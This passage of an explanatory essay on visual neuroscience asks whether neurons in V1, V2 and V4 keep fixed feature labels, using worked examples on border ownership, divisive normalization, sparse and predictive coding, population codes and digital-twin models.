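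Finally, they used patterned light to switch on about 18 illusory-bar neurons at a time while the mouse saw no image. They gave the classifier the activity of the other neurons, leaving out any within 50 micrometres of a target because the light might have activated those directly. The classifier picked the matching bar image in a median of 37% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. When they switched on neurons that respond to the separate parts, the figure was 23%. So two groups of neurons that both fire for the same image affect other neurons differently, and a label based on that image could not capture the difference. The experiment does not establish that the mouse saw a bar.

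Even this effect may depend on how many neurons are active. In *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025) stimulated groups of mouse V1 neurons tuned to one orientation. The stimulation either completed the matching activity pattern or cancelled it, depending on the size of the group.

### Natural images

Labels usually come from simple test patterns, and they may not describe well how neurons respond to ordinary scenes. In 2004, Stephen David, Vinje and Gallant fitted two models to each V1 neuron they studied in awake macaques, one from its responses to natural movies and one from its responses to rapid sequences of gratings. On new natural movies, the movie model's predictions were on average more than twice as accurate as the grating model's. The models differed mainly in what suppressed the neuron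 and when. The experimenters' description of what triggered a neuron therefore depended on the stimuli they had tested it with.

The same may be true of the rule that a matching surround suppresses most. In *Statistics of natural scenes shape contextual modulation in the visual cortex*, Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues trained neural networks to predict how mouse V1 neurons respond to natural images. They used the networks to design surrounds that would most strengthen or weaken a neuron's response to its best centre pattern, and confirmed the effects in live mice. The strengthening surrounds tended to continue the centre pattern and the weakening ones tended to break it up, which is the opposite of the usual result with gratings. These neurons' firing may therefore carry information about whether a local pattern belongs to a larger one. But since Fu and colleagues designed the surrounds around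 each neuron's best pattern, it is unclear whether a different centre would need a different surround.

In V2 the surround helps to create a preference that is weak without it. Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, compared synthetic textures that had the statistical structure of photographs with noise that had the same mix of orientations and fine and coarse detail. For each of 42 neurons they calculated

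M = (R_texture − R_noise) / (R_texture + R_noise)

The average was 0.08 when the image just filled the receptive field and 0.18 for the largest images. A neuron with exactly those values would fire 17% more spikes for the texture than for the noise in the small patch, and 44% more in the large one. V1 neurons, on average, fire equally for texture and noise.

### Neurons with two features

A label that names only what excites a neuron can be incomplete even without a surround. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, analysed recordings of 453 V1 and 394 V4 neurons from macaques viewing thousands of natural images. They trained a network to predict each neuron's responses, kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons that the networks predicted well, and ran 1.2 million images through the models of those neurons.

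Some neurons behaved like classic detectors, almost silent for most images and very active for a few. Others fired steadily even when the screen was grey, and natural images could raise or lower their firing rates. For these neurons, the images that most reduced firing resembled one another about as much as the images that most increased it. So these neurons were sensitive to two features, one that excited them and one that suppressed them.

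Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes per second for a grey screen, 50 for fine vertical stripes and 5 for a coarse diagonal texture. "Fine vertical stripes" fairly summarises the images that drive it most strongly, but an observer can't tell from that label what a rate of 5 means. A neuron that is silent at rest cannot signal a second feature by firing less. The findings therefore extend the description of a neuron's trigger to include what suppresses it, which makes low firing rates informative.

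A simple cell's preferred stripes also suppress it when light and dark are exchanged, so Karantzas and Franke's team checked whether this effect explained all their findings. In an earlier version of the work, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) simulated ideal simple and complex cells. As expected, the light-dark reversal of their preferred stripes activated the simulated simple cells least, while the complex cells had no consistent least-activating image. Many real V1 neurons had least-activating images that differed from their preferred ones in orientation, coarseness or texture. In the recordings, the images that the networks predicted would activate these neurons least did push them below their resting rates. Karantzas and colleagues matched the images for overall contrast, but they caution that this does not fully equalise contrast for neurons that respond nonlinearly, so some of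 the suppression may still come from contrast.

### Would a longer label be enough?

A sceptic could accept most of these results and still defend fixed labels. Only 18% of top-layer V1 neurons showed border ownership, and only 4.3% of upper-layer neurons in mice met the test for illusory bars. Lamme's effect was nearly universal, but it may be a gain change. The more striking effects are often in V2 and V4, where nobody would expect a label as simple as "edge". Where the old label fails, a longer one such as "edge owned by the object on its left" might work just as well.

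The sceptic's best evidence is border ownership. According to von der Heydt, a neuron keeps its preferred side even after hundreds of responses to varied stimuli. Zhou and colleagues found that in more complex displays some neurons signalled the same side throughout and others failed to signal a side, but very few reversed. If the label is right, the preference measured with plain squares should also hold in photographs, and *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes* reports that it does in a subset of V2 cells.

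The longer label still applies when the neurons' response appears to reverse. Von der Heydt describes a display in which a square owns the edge in the receptive field. When the experimenters added three more squares, people generally saw two transparent bars crossing, with the edge now belonging to the bar on its other side. The neurons' ownership signal switched sides too. When the experimenters rounded the corners, people saw four separate squares, and the signal switched back. The label "owned by the left" still fits these neurons, provided that "owned" refers to how the visual system interprets the image.

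An observer could read which side owns the border from the neuron's firing rate whether or not feedback produces the signal. Von der Heydt proposes feedback from cells that detect whole objects, and Franken and Reynolds (2021), in *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex*, found that in V4 the signal appears first in the deep layers, unlike responses to small stimuli. The model in *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* produces such signals without feedback.

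The longer label is less reliable when time and attention vary. In one of von der Heydt's experiments, a square appeared on one side of the edge and was then replaced by two plain regions, which left it unclear which side owned the edge. For about a second, the neuron's firing still depended on where the square had been, although the display was now the same in either case. In another experiment, attention to the figure on a neuron's preferred side increased its firing whichever figure owned the edge. If a neuron prefers the left, a high rate could therefore mean that the object on the left owns the edge now, that it did a moment ago, or that the monkey is attending to it. "Left" is still a good label for the neuron's preference, but an observer who has only the firing rate cannot tell which of these is true.

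## Can a neuron keep a fixed role while its responses change?

In several models of V1, each neuron always does the same job in the same calculation, but its firing rate changes with the surroundings because the calculation includes other neurons. Similarly, a student graded on a curve can get a lower mark for the same answers because the rest of the class did better. The marking rule hasn't changed, but the mark alone doesn't show how good the answers were. If one of these models is right, a variable response is not enough to show that a neuron's role varies.

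### Divisive normalization

Heeger (1992) proposed one of these models because the standard description of V1 cells, based on weighted sums of the image, did not explain many measurements. In Heeger's version, V1 cells inhibit one another, which scales their responses down as contrast rises. The network does this through divisive normalization, dividing each neuron's input by the combined activity of a large pool of neurons. For example, Cavanaugh and colleagues' model of size tuning divides the signal from a narrow region by the signal from a broad one. Carandini calls the broad region the "suppressive field" and explains that it sets how strongly the cell responds, while the receptive field makes the cell selective.

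Take a cell whose receptive field contains a grating of its preferred orientation with contrast C, while the surround contains another grating with contrast S. Contrast runs from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, the cell's response in spikes per second might be

R = 100 C² / (0.04 + C² + w S²)

The constant 0.04 keeps the denominator above zero and sets the contrast at which a lone grating drives the cell to half its maximum rate of 100, which is 0.2. The weight w sets how much the surround counts. Here it is 1 for surround stripes at the cell's preferred orientation and 0.2 for stripes at right angles to it.

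| Centre contrast | Surround | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 86 |
| 0.5 | Preferred orientation, contrast 0.5 | 46 |
| 0.5 | Right angles, contrast 0.5 | 74 |
| 0.186 | None | 46 |
| 0.05 | None | 5.9 |
| 0.05 | Preferred orientation, contrast 0.05 | 5.6 |

An observer who sees a rate of 46 cannot tell whether the cell is responding to a strong grating with a matching surround or a much fainter grating alone. The formula is the same in every row, so the ambiguity arises without any change in the cell. The last two rows also reproduce the V1 finding that surround suppression is weaker at low contrast. The matching surround cuts the response by 46% at high contrast but only by about 6% at low contrast, because the constant then dominates the denominator.

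Like any gain change, the division doesn't alter the cell's preferred orientation, so "vertical edge" would still be a fair label for a cell that prefers vertical.

Experiments that leave out the surround also support the idea of division. V1 responses level off as contrast rises, and they do so in the same way for a badly oriented grating, even though the cell is then firing far fewer spikes. A maximum firing rate would not explain this, but it makes sense if the denominator depends on the contrast of the image rather than on the cell's own rate. Cross-orientation suppression is further evidence. Carandini describes a cat V1 cell that did not respond to a grating at right angles to its preferred one. When that grating was laid over the preferred one, the cell responded as if the preferred grating were lower in contrast.

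The same stimulus can even excite a cell in one setting and suppress it in another. Let c₁ be the contrast of a grating that drives the cell well and c₂ the contrast of one that drives it weakly. A simple version of the model, without the squares, is

R = (100c₁ + 20c₂) / (0.1 + c₁ + c₂)

At a contrast of 0.5, the weak grating alone produces 17 spikes per second, the good grating alone produces 83, and both together produce 55. So the weak grating raises the response by 17 spikes per second when the screen is otherwise blank and lowers it by 28 when the good grating is present. Physiologists have recorded this switch in V1. A list of what excites the cell and what suppresses it would have to include the weak grating in both categories, although its weight in the formula is always 20.

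Heeger (1993) made the same case for cells that respond to one direction of motion. In the model, direction selectivity comes from the weighted sum, and the behaviour that seems to contradict it comes from squaring and normalization. Because normalization takes a moment to act, the model cells fire a burst when a stimulus appears, and the burst is shorter at high contrast. An observer would need to know how long the stimulus had been on, as well as what surrounded it, to interpret a cell's response.

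### Sparse coding and explaining away

Normalization takes the receptive field as given. Sparse coding starts from a goal instead, which is to rebuild the image from as few active units as possible. Olshausen and Field's 1996 model, the ancestor of the SAE, learned edge-like patterns from photographs this way. Each unit *i* has a direction **d**ᵢ, the pattern it contributes, and a strength aᵢ. For an image **x**, a common form of the model looks for the strengths that minimise

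½‖x − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

As in SAE training, the two terms are a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. Once training has fixed the directions, the model still has to search for the best strengths for each new image. This search is called inference. (An SAE skips it and computes all the strengths in one pass.)

Inference can give a unit different strengths for two images that fit its direction equally well. Let **d**₁ = (1, 0) and **d**₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length one, and their overlap, the sum of the products of their entries, is 0.8. A simple filter for feature 1 would measure the overlap between the image and **d**₁. With λ = 0.05, two images give these results:

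| | Image is **d**₂ | Image is 0.8 **d**₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Output of filter 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output of filter 2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Inferred strength of feature 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Inferred strength of feature 2 | 0.95 | 0 |

Filter 1 responds equally to both images, but inference gives feature 1 a strength of zero for the first and 0.75 for the second. Feature 2 alone can rebuild almost all of the first image, with a total loss of about 0.05. Feature 1 alone gives a loss of at least about 0.22, because it cannot rebuild the image's second entry. With a smaller λ, feature 1's strength would approach 0.8 for the second image and stay at zero for the first.

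Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet grass is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence once you know the sprinkler was on. Similarly, an image that resembles **d**₁ is evidence for feature 1 until feature 2 accounts for the resemblance.

Neurons could do this by inhibiting one another. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) describes a network in which each unit receives its filter's output minus, for every other active unit, that unit's strength times the overlap between the two units' directions. A unit becomes active only if the result is above λ, and its strength is the result minus λ. For the first image, unit 1 receives 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.04, which is below λ = 0.05, so it stays silent. For the second, unit 2 is silent and does not inhibit unit 1, which therefore has a strength of 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75.

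Unit 1 has a fixed role here, because whenever it is active it adds **d**₁ to the reconstruction. Its silence is harder to interpret, because the image could look nothing like **d**₁, or it could look a lot like **d**₁ but even more like something else.

### Surround effects from a fixed dictionary

Zhu and Rozell trained a dictionary on natural scenes, fixed it, and repeated classic V1 experiments on 72 of its units. They used the same settings throughout and did not build in any surround effects. The units still showed size tuning, a larger preferred size at low contrast, and suppression that was strongest when the surround had the preferred orientation.

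The clearest case is a bar that grows longer. Many V1 cells fire less once the bar extends past a certain length. In the model, a short bar fits one unit best, and that unit responds strongly. As the bar grows beyond the unit's receptive field, the unit's own input stops rising, but the inhibition it receives keeps growing. Most of that inhibition comes from units in line with the first that fit the longer bar better.

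The effects mostly have the right direction but are weaker than in animals:

| Measurement | Model | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred size at low contrast ÷ preferred size at high contrast | 1.16 | 2.3 in one study |
| Best response with a surround ÷ response to the centre alone, high contrast | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| The same, low contrast | 1.31 | 1.71 |
| Response with a mask at right angles ÷ response without it, low contrast | 0.59 | 0.11 |
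| The same, high contrast | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The strength of the effects also depends on how long the network runs on each frame of a moving stimulus, a choice that has little to do with sparse coding. Zhu and Rozell gave it only 25 steps per frame, to imitate the slowness of real neurons. When they let the competition run to the end, it completely suppressed far more units than in real V1. The model therefore gives a good reason for surround suppression to exist, but weaker evidence about how much there should be.

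Units in this model inhibit each other directly only if their receptive fields overlap, but real surrounds can reach many times further. Capparelli, Pawelzik and Ernst (2019), in *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects*, added long-range links. Their model describes two neighbouring patches of an image, *u* and *v*, with the same dictionary. The features in patch *u* are

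b_u = a_u + C a_v

where **a**_u and **a**_v are the strengths inferred for the two patches, and the matrix C records which features tend to occur together in neighbouring patches of natural images. An edge in one patch, for example, makes an edge in line with it more likely in the next. After training, the strongest links joined units with similar preferred orientations, much like the horizontal connections in V1.

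Capparelli and colleagues then measured size tuning. In recordings from cats, 44% of cells had lost less than 10% of their peak response at the largest stimulus size, compared with 38% in the model. Removing the model's long-range links raised its figure to 64%, so the links produced much of the suppression. The model also reproduced a switch seen in some V1 cells, in which the same surround strengthens the response to a faint centre and weakens the response to a strong one.

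The model contains two groups of neurons, one for **a** and one for **b**. The long-range links mostly increased suppression in the first group and reduced it in the second. Two cells with the same preferred edge could therefore react to the same surround in opposite ways because they represent different steps of the calculation. A label such as "vertical edge" would fit both cells but would leave out which step each one represents.

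Neither model is a realistic circuit. Capparelli and colleagues point out that their model lets one neuron directly excite some cells and inhibit others, which real neurons generally do not do.

### Predictive coding

In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 predictive coding model, higher visual areas send predictions of the input down to lower areas, which subtract the predictions and send up only the error. In the worked example above, feature 2 rebuilds the first image as 0.95 **d**₂, which leaves an error of 0.05 **d**₂. A neuron that signals this error would be almost silent, even though the image contains a strong pattern. Its label should be something like "vertical edge that the higher area did not predict".

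Predictive coding can be mathematically the same as sparse coding, though it seems very different. Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, compared the quantities that the two models minimise. In a two-layer network, the models are identical if the prediction is a plain weighted sum and both models keep the directions dᵢ at length one. The error neurons in the first layer compute x − Σ aᵢdᵢ, and the neurons in the second layer hold the strengths aᵢ.

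Lian and Burkitt also linked both models to normalization. For a single neuron with a single input, they found a penalty on high firing rates that makes sparse coding produce exactly the response curve of divisive normalization. They could not find such a simple formula for a whole network, but a network they trained on natural images with a similar penalty learned edge-like receptive fields. Its responses levelled off at high contrast, unlike those of Zhu and Rozell's network.

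This makes it hard to work out a neuron's role from its response curve. The same curve could come from a neuron that measures a pattern relative to everything nearby, or from one that signals how much of the pattern the best reconstruction contains. Both roles are fixed, but an observer should draw different conclusions from each.

Evidence about wiring helps only a little in choosing between predictive coding and normalization. When Nurminen and colleagues silenced feedback from V2 in marmosets, suppression from the nearby surround almost disappeared. Predictive coding would explain this, because its predictions come from higher areas. But feedback could also contribute to a normalization pool, as *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* proposes. The experiment shows that V2 is involved in the suppression, but not which calculation produces it.

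### Flexible normalization

Better evidence supports a different change to the normalization model. In the plain version, the surround always contributes to normalization, by an amount that depends only on its contrast, position and orientation. Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz (2012), in *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics*, suggested that it should contribute only to the extent that it is statistically related to the centre. If both show the same patch of grass, the surround helps to predict the centre, and dividing by it removes the repetition, but if the centre shows grass and the surround shows sky, there is little repetition to remove.

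In a simplified form, this adds one factor to the earlier formula:

R = 100 C² / (0.04 + C² + q w S²)

Here q is the probability, judged from the image, that the centre and surround belong together. With both contrasts at 0.5 and w = 1, the response is 46 if q is 1, 60 if q is 0.5 and 86 if q is 0. The same surround contrast can therefore nearly halve the response or have no effect, depending on q.

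In 2015, physiologists tested this in macaque V1 by showing natural photographs in small and large windows. Suppression varied a lot from one photograph to another, and the flexible version of normalization predicted this variation better than plain normalization, which did not predict it well. Switching off the surround in the model for randomly chosen images did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from ignoring the surround for some images.

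The experimenters also ran controls on 91 neurons in one animal. For ten photographs in which the model classified centre and surround as belonging together, the large image evoked on average 34% of the response to the small one. Scrambling the surround, which kept its mix of orientations and of fine and coarse detail but destroyed its structure, raised the response to 82%. The experimenters also rotated the surround or blended pairs of photographs to vary q gradually. Suppression grew steadily with q, while the total drive from the surround hardly changed. It is not obvious how plain normalization could produce this result, because its denominator depends on that drive.

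Flexible normalization could also explain why the surround that most suppresses a broadly tuned cell is usually the one that matches the centre, even if the cell prefers another orientation. If w were fixed, the same surround would be the most suppressive whatever the centre showed. Including q in the formula makes a matching surround count more, because it is more likely to belong with the centre.

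The rule is still fixed in this model, but it is much harder for an observer to apply. To interpret one firing rate, the observer has to know whether the visual system treated the centre and the surround as parts of one thing. The surround may also affect how certain the visual system is about a feature. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* links this uncertainty to how much a neuron's response varies between repeats of the same image, which an observer cannot measure from a single response.

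### Responses the models do not explain

These models account for most of what physiologists have found with gratings, including size tuning, its dependence on contrast, and orientation-tuned suppression. They work less well for natural scenes. A normalization model in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* predicted macaque responses to natural images better than models without normalization but not as well as the best neural networks, and it mainly addressed effects inside the receptive field. *Sensory noise predicts divisive reshaping of receptive fields* gives a possible reason. In that model, neurons that estimate features as well as possible from noisy input inhibit each other by division, but the usual normalization formula describes the result only for simple stimuli.

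Some findings do not fit the formula. Plain normalization only changes gain, so it cannot make a neuron fire when its receptive field is empty, as many mouse neurons do. It also cannot explain border ownership if the pool weights both sides of the edge equally. Carandini accepts that the model may not explain cells with more complicated surround effects, such as responses to a change of orientation, but argues that most cells do not show them.

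Capparelli and colleagues' model is less restricted. Its equation for **b**_u allows a neuron in the second group to fire when its own patch is blank, if the neighbouring patch contains a feature that usually accompanies the missing one. The neuron's role would then be to represent what is probably there, and the label "vertical edge" would be correct only in that looser sense.

Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues found that surrounds that continue the centre pattern tended to strengthen responses in mice. Under flexible normalization, these surrounds should weaken responses, because a surround suppresses more when it belongs with the centre. The difference may be due to species or to how the team designed its images, but for now no single fixed rule covers both results.

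### Why an observer needs the other neurons

Suppose the first normalization formula is exactly right and an observer knows all its constants. The cell from the table fires 46 spikes per second. A second cell with the same receptive field prefers a slightly different orientation and fires 23. If the two cells share a denominator, dividing one rate by the other cancels it, and the ratio of two to one gives information about the orientation, whatever the surround contains.

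The observer cannot infer the contrast from the ratio alone, because a faint grating with no surround gives the same two rates. Telling these cases apart requires a third cell, whose receptive field is in the first cell's surround. If the third cell also fires 46 spikes per second, there is a strong grating in both receptive fields, whereas if it is silent, there is only a faint grating in the first cell's receptive field.

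Sparse coding allows a similar correction. In the worked example, both images had an overlap of 0.8 with **d**₁, but feature 1's strength was 0 for the first and 0.75 for the second. An observer who knows the strengths of both features can estimate the overlap by adding feature 1's strength to 0.8 times feature 2's. This gives 0.76 for the first image and 0.75 for the second, both close to the true overlap of 0.8.

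Real neurons do not all share one denominator, and some of the signals in the denominator may come from outside V1. Carandini notes that gratings drifting faster than about 20 cycles per second can suppress V1 cells while barely making any of them fire, and takes this as a sign that the suppression starts in the relay between the eye and the cortex.

Ringach (2019), in *The geometry of masking in neural populations*, recorded 3,920 V1 neurons while mice watched a grating that turned slowly through every orientation, either alone or on top of a fixed vertical grating. Adding the vertical grating scaled down some neurons' responses, as normalization predicts. Other neurons fell silent, stayed the same or fired more. Some hardly responded to any single grating but fired vigorously when the two gratings crossed at right angles. A label based on single gratings would miss what those cells respond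 to best.

The responses of the population as a whole changed in a more orderly way. Ringach treated the firing rates of all the neurons as one vector. When a mouse started to run, the vector mostly changed in length and kept its direction, so the direction indicated the stimulus more reliably than any single neuron's rate. The vertical grating did change the direction, but the same linear map and shift could account for its effect at every orientation. An observer with access to the whole population might therefore correct for the extra grating without a separate rule for each cell. Ringach tested only one fixed grating, which covered the receptive fields as well as the surround, so it is not yet clear whether such a simple correction would work for the surround alone or for natural scenes.

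## What replaced the fixed feature detector?

Neuroscientists never settled on one replacement. Some kept the feature detector and added mechanisms that adjust how strongly it responds. Others thought it explained too little of V1 to be worth repairing, or that single neurons were the wrong thing to label. The neuroscientist Romain Brette objected to the idea that neurons code for things at all. More recently, several laboratories have trained artificial networks to predict a neuron's response to any picture without giving the neuron a label.

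### The repaired detector

Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005) argued in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* that scientists know what the visual system does when they can predict its responses to arbitrary stimuli, including natural scenes. They thought models built from fixed receptive fields might pass this strict test if the models also included mechanisms, such as normalization, that adjust a cell's responsiveness based on context and recent stimuli. On this view, "vertical edge" still describes what a cell selects for, and the added mechanisms determine how strongly it responds.

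Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells, which did not fit a map of excitatory and inhibitory areas, are a good example of what a repair can achieve. The standard repair gives such a cell two fixed sets of weights, **k**₁ and **k**₂. Both match stripes of the same orientation and width, but the second set is shifted sideways by a quarter of a cycle. For an image **s**, the response is

R = (**k**₁·**s**)² + (**k**₂·**s**)²

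where each product is a weighted sum over the points of the image. Suppose that the first sum is 1 and the second is 0 for some grating. If the grating slides along until the first sum is 0.6, the second will be 0.8, and the squares still add up to 1. Swapping light and dark only changes the signs of the sums, which makes no difference after squaring. So a fixed rule can explain a cell that seemed to have no fixed map. When physiologists estimated such weights for complex cells in cats, the weights predicted each cell's preferred orientation to within about 4 degrees on average. Some cells in monkeys needed further sets of weights, including suppressive ones.

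Experiments with photographs also gave some support to the repaired detector. Researchers flashed hundreds of photographs at ferrets and compared the responses of simple cells with predictions from the receptive field alone. The correlation was 0.73 for the best-predicted cell. The photograph that excited this cell most had an edge in about the expected place and at the expected angle. Light and dark were reversed, so the cell fired when the photograph disappeared. David Tolhurst, who wrote this part of the review, saw little evidence that other effects could fundamentally change what triggers a simple cell.

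Tolhurst also noticed that the definitions prevent any simple cell from proving the theory wrong. A cell counts as simple only if a map predicts its responses, and if the map fails badly, the cell is classed as complex.

The models did worse further along the visual pathway. Carandini and colleagues estimated that the models accounted for about 80% of the variance in retinal responses, mostly to simple flickering stimuli. In V1 the models accounted for about 40% of the explainable variance during natural viewing, and in V4 for about 10%. Explainable variance excludes variation between repeats of the same stimulus, which no model based on the stimulus could predict. But nobody had yet built a V1 model with many of the known mechanisms and tested it on natural movies, so it was too early to say that the repaired detector had failed.

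### The other 85%

One contributor to the review doubted that further repairs would be enough. Bruno Olshausen had estimated with David Field that as much as 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained. Olshausen, in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, reaches this figure by multiplying the share of neurons that physiologists had studied properly by the share of those neurons' variance that models explained:

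0.4 × (0.3 to 0.4) = 0.12 to 0.16

The 0.4 is an estimate of sampling bias. Olshausen estimated that physiologists miss 5 to 10% of neurons because their electrical signals are small, another 5 to 10% because they don't respond to the usual stimuli, and 50 to 60% because they rarely fire. These groups overlap, so 40% seemed a generous figure for the share that physiologists do record. The evidence for the largest group is indirect. Studies of the brain's energy use suggest that neurons in primate cortex average less than one spike per second, but many physiologists report background rates well above that.

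An experimenter who lowers an electrode and listens for spikes tends to find the most active cells. For example, suppose firing rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 spike per second, and the experimenter notices only cells that fire faster than that. The sample will include 37% of the cells, and their average rate will be 2 spikes per second.

The multiplication counts every unstudied neuron as completely unexplained. If the standard model worked just as well for those neurons, it would explain 30 to 40% of V1's activity rather than 15%. The 85% therefore includes activity that the model might explain but had not been tested on. Explained variance can also understate how accurate a label is, because a model can be right about what triggers a cell and still predict its responses poorly if it misses changes in gain.

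Olshausen argued that receptive-field models of V1 have a bigger problem than missing gain changes. They miss many bursts of firing completely and predict others that never happen. In the relay between the eye and the cortex, a receptive-field model predicts nearly every burst and mainly gets the size wrong, which a change of gain can often correct. Olshausen and colleagues showed movies to anaesthetised cats and compared V1 responses with predictions from each cell's receptive field. Most correlations were well below 0.5, and a few were close to zero. The predictions left out normalization, so this is evidence against the receptive field alone, not against a model that adds normalization. The ferret results may look better partly because they came from brief still pictures.

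Olshausen also doubted that describing cells one at a time would work, because less than 5% of the excitatory input to V1's layer 4 comes from the thalamic relay. Most of the rest comes from other cortical neurons, so a good model of one neuron may need to include others recorded at the same time. Experimenters also can't try every stimulus, because a patch of just 8 by 8 points with 64 shades of grey has more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible images.

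### Labelling populations

If neurons depend so heavily on one another, it may make more sense to describe them together. In 2019, Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham argued for a "neural population doctrine", in which the basic unit of computation is a population of neurons rather than a single neuron. In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two kinds of explanation, one based on particular neurons and their connections, the other based on the patterns of activity a whole population can produce.

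The best argument for the population view is that the combined firing rates of several neurons can identify something that each neuron's rate leaves ambiguous. Suppose one neuron fires 20 + 5a + 5b spikes per second and another fires 20 + 5a − 5b. Let a be 1 for a vertical edge and −1 for a horizontal one, and let b be 1 if the animal is running and −1 if it is still. The first neuron fires 20 spikes per second for a vertical edge while the animal is still, and also for a horizontal edge while it runs. But the sum of the two rates is 40 + 10a, which depends only on orientation, so the label "vertical edge" fits the sum better than it fits either neuron. The difference between the rates is 10b, which shows whether the animal is running.

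The sum can also mislead an observer in a new context. If a surround halves the first neuron's rate and leaves the second's unchanged, they will misjudge the orientation by using the old formula. A similar change occurred on a larger scale in Ringach's mice, where adding a second grating changed the direction of the population's activity. Population labels can be more reliable than single-neuron labels, but researchers still have to check them outside the conditions in which they were established.

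Individual neurons also have properties that a purely joint description would miss. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a model of mouse visual cortex that could identify a neuron's anatomical type from its modelled responses. Related studies used the same model to predict which neurons connect to which. So we can learn about a neuron's place in the circuit from a description of its own responses.

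### Whose code is it?

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) objected to labels for both neurons and populations. If an experimenter rotates a bar, keeps everything else fixed and finds that a neuron's firing rate varies with the angle, "this neuron codes for orientation" is a fair summary of the experiment. But it may not hold in other conditions, where the rate may also depend on contrast, the surround or what the animal is doing.

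Brette's larger complaint is that neuroscientists treat this correlation as an explanation when they say the brain "reads" or "decodes" the neuron. The experimenter, who chose the bar, can match the firing to it, but the brain has only the firing to go on.

The journal published 27 commentaries, and Brette replied to them in *Neural coding* (2019). Schultz and Gava defended a broad definition of a neural code as the set of rules that relate sensory events to neural activity. Brette's counterexample was the heart, whose cells fire faster when an animal runs. Few people would say that the heart encodes running speed, but the definition doesn't explain why not.

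De Wit and colleagues agreed that researchers often focus too much on what an experimenter can decode, and proposed asking what the brain could decode instead. Brette answered that decoding means recovering the original message, and the brain does not turn its activity back into an angle in degrees. Lehky and Sereno suggested looking at populations of neurons and the relations between their responses. Brette thought this changed little, because a list of firing rates needs an interpreter just as much as a single rate does, and the experimenter is the one who notices the relations.

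Other commentators thought the coding metaphor had been useful. Garson credited it with helping the early twentieth-century physiologist Edgar Adrian ask how neural firing relates to a stimulus. Brette replied that scientists study how air pressure relates to rain without supposing that either encodes the other. But he accepted that the metaphor could be useful for sensory receptors and perhaps for the optic nerve, where signals pass through a narrow channel.

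The V1 experiments support Brette's warning about going beyond the original experiment, though some labels hold across a wider range of stimuli than others. For example, some V2 cells have the same border-ownership preference in photographs as with plain squares. The complaint about decoding matters more to someone who wants to explain how the brain works than to an outside observer who only wants to infer the stimulus. A heart monitor can give a fair estimate of how hard someone is running, whether or not the heart "encodes" running, but the estimate will be wrong if the runner has a fever or has just had a fright.

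### Digital twins

A digital twin is an artificial network that researchers train to reproduce the responses of particular neurons. It takes a picture or video as input and predicts how strongly each neuron will respond. Walker, Sinz and colleagues, in *Inception in visual cortex*, used twins to search for the image that would most excite each neuron in mouse V1. They called their procedure an inception loop:

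1. Record the neurons while the mouse looks at many natural images.
2. Train a network to predict each neuron's response.
3. Take a starting image, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the predicted response, and adjust the pixels to increase it. Repeat this many times.
4. Show the finished image to the same neuron in the living animal, and compare the response with responses to control images.

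The finished images excited their neurons significantly more than the controls did. Many looked quite different from the small patch of stripes that the standard model suggests. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes one of the researchers as saying that some neurons responded best to checkerboards or sharp corners, although the team had expected simple edges. The last step of the loop matters because a network can easily respond strongly to odd patterns that do not excite the neuron.

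A best image is only one point in a neuron's range of responses. It does not show what suppresses the neuron, which matters for the two-feature neurons that Karantzas and colleagues found. The twin, however, predicts the neuron's response to every image.

Wang and colleagues built a much larger twin. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. They trained the main part of the network, the core, on about 66,000 neurons from eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of responses to natural video. For a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and trained only the parts that deal with the animal's view of the screen, its running and pupil size, and the individual neurons. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the data would allow, so a perfect model would score 1.

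| Test | Model trained on one recording | Model with the shared core |
|---|---|---|
| Video needed for a median accuracy above 0.65 on new natural videos | More than 60 minutes | Less than 30 minutes |
| Video needed for a median accuracy above 0.55 on drifting patches of stripes | More than an hour | 16 minutes |
| Median accuracy on natural video in a set of 14 shorter recordings | 0.48–0.65 | 0.58–0.76 |

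The stripes in the second row are an especially useful test because the researchers trained the model only on natural video. The model also predicted responses to other artificial stimuli, including flashing dots and moving noise, better than models trained on one recording.

The shared-core model in the last row explains roughly 34 to 58% of the explainable variance, estimated by squaring its accuracy. That range includes the 40% figure from 2005, but the earlier figure came from a small number of monkey neurons. Wang and colleagues tested their model on about 8,000 to 10,000 neurons in each new mouse, across several visual areas. This partly answers Olshausen's complaint about sampling, though much of the variance remains unexplained.

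### Does prediction count as understanding?

A perfect digital twin would pass Carandini and colleagues' test, because it would predict the response to any stimulus. But they also wanted a compact description of what each neuron computes, and a deep network is not compact. Researchers may therefore seem to understand neither the neuron nor the network that models it.

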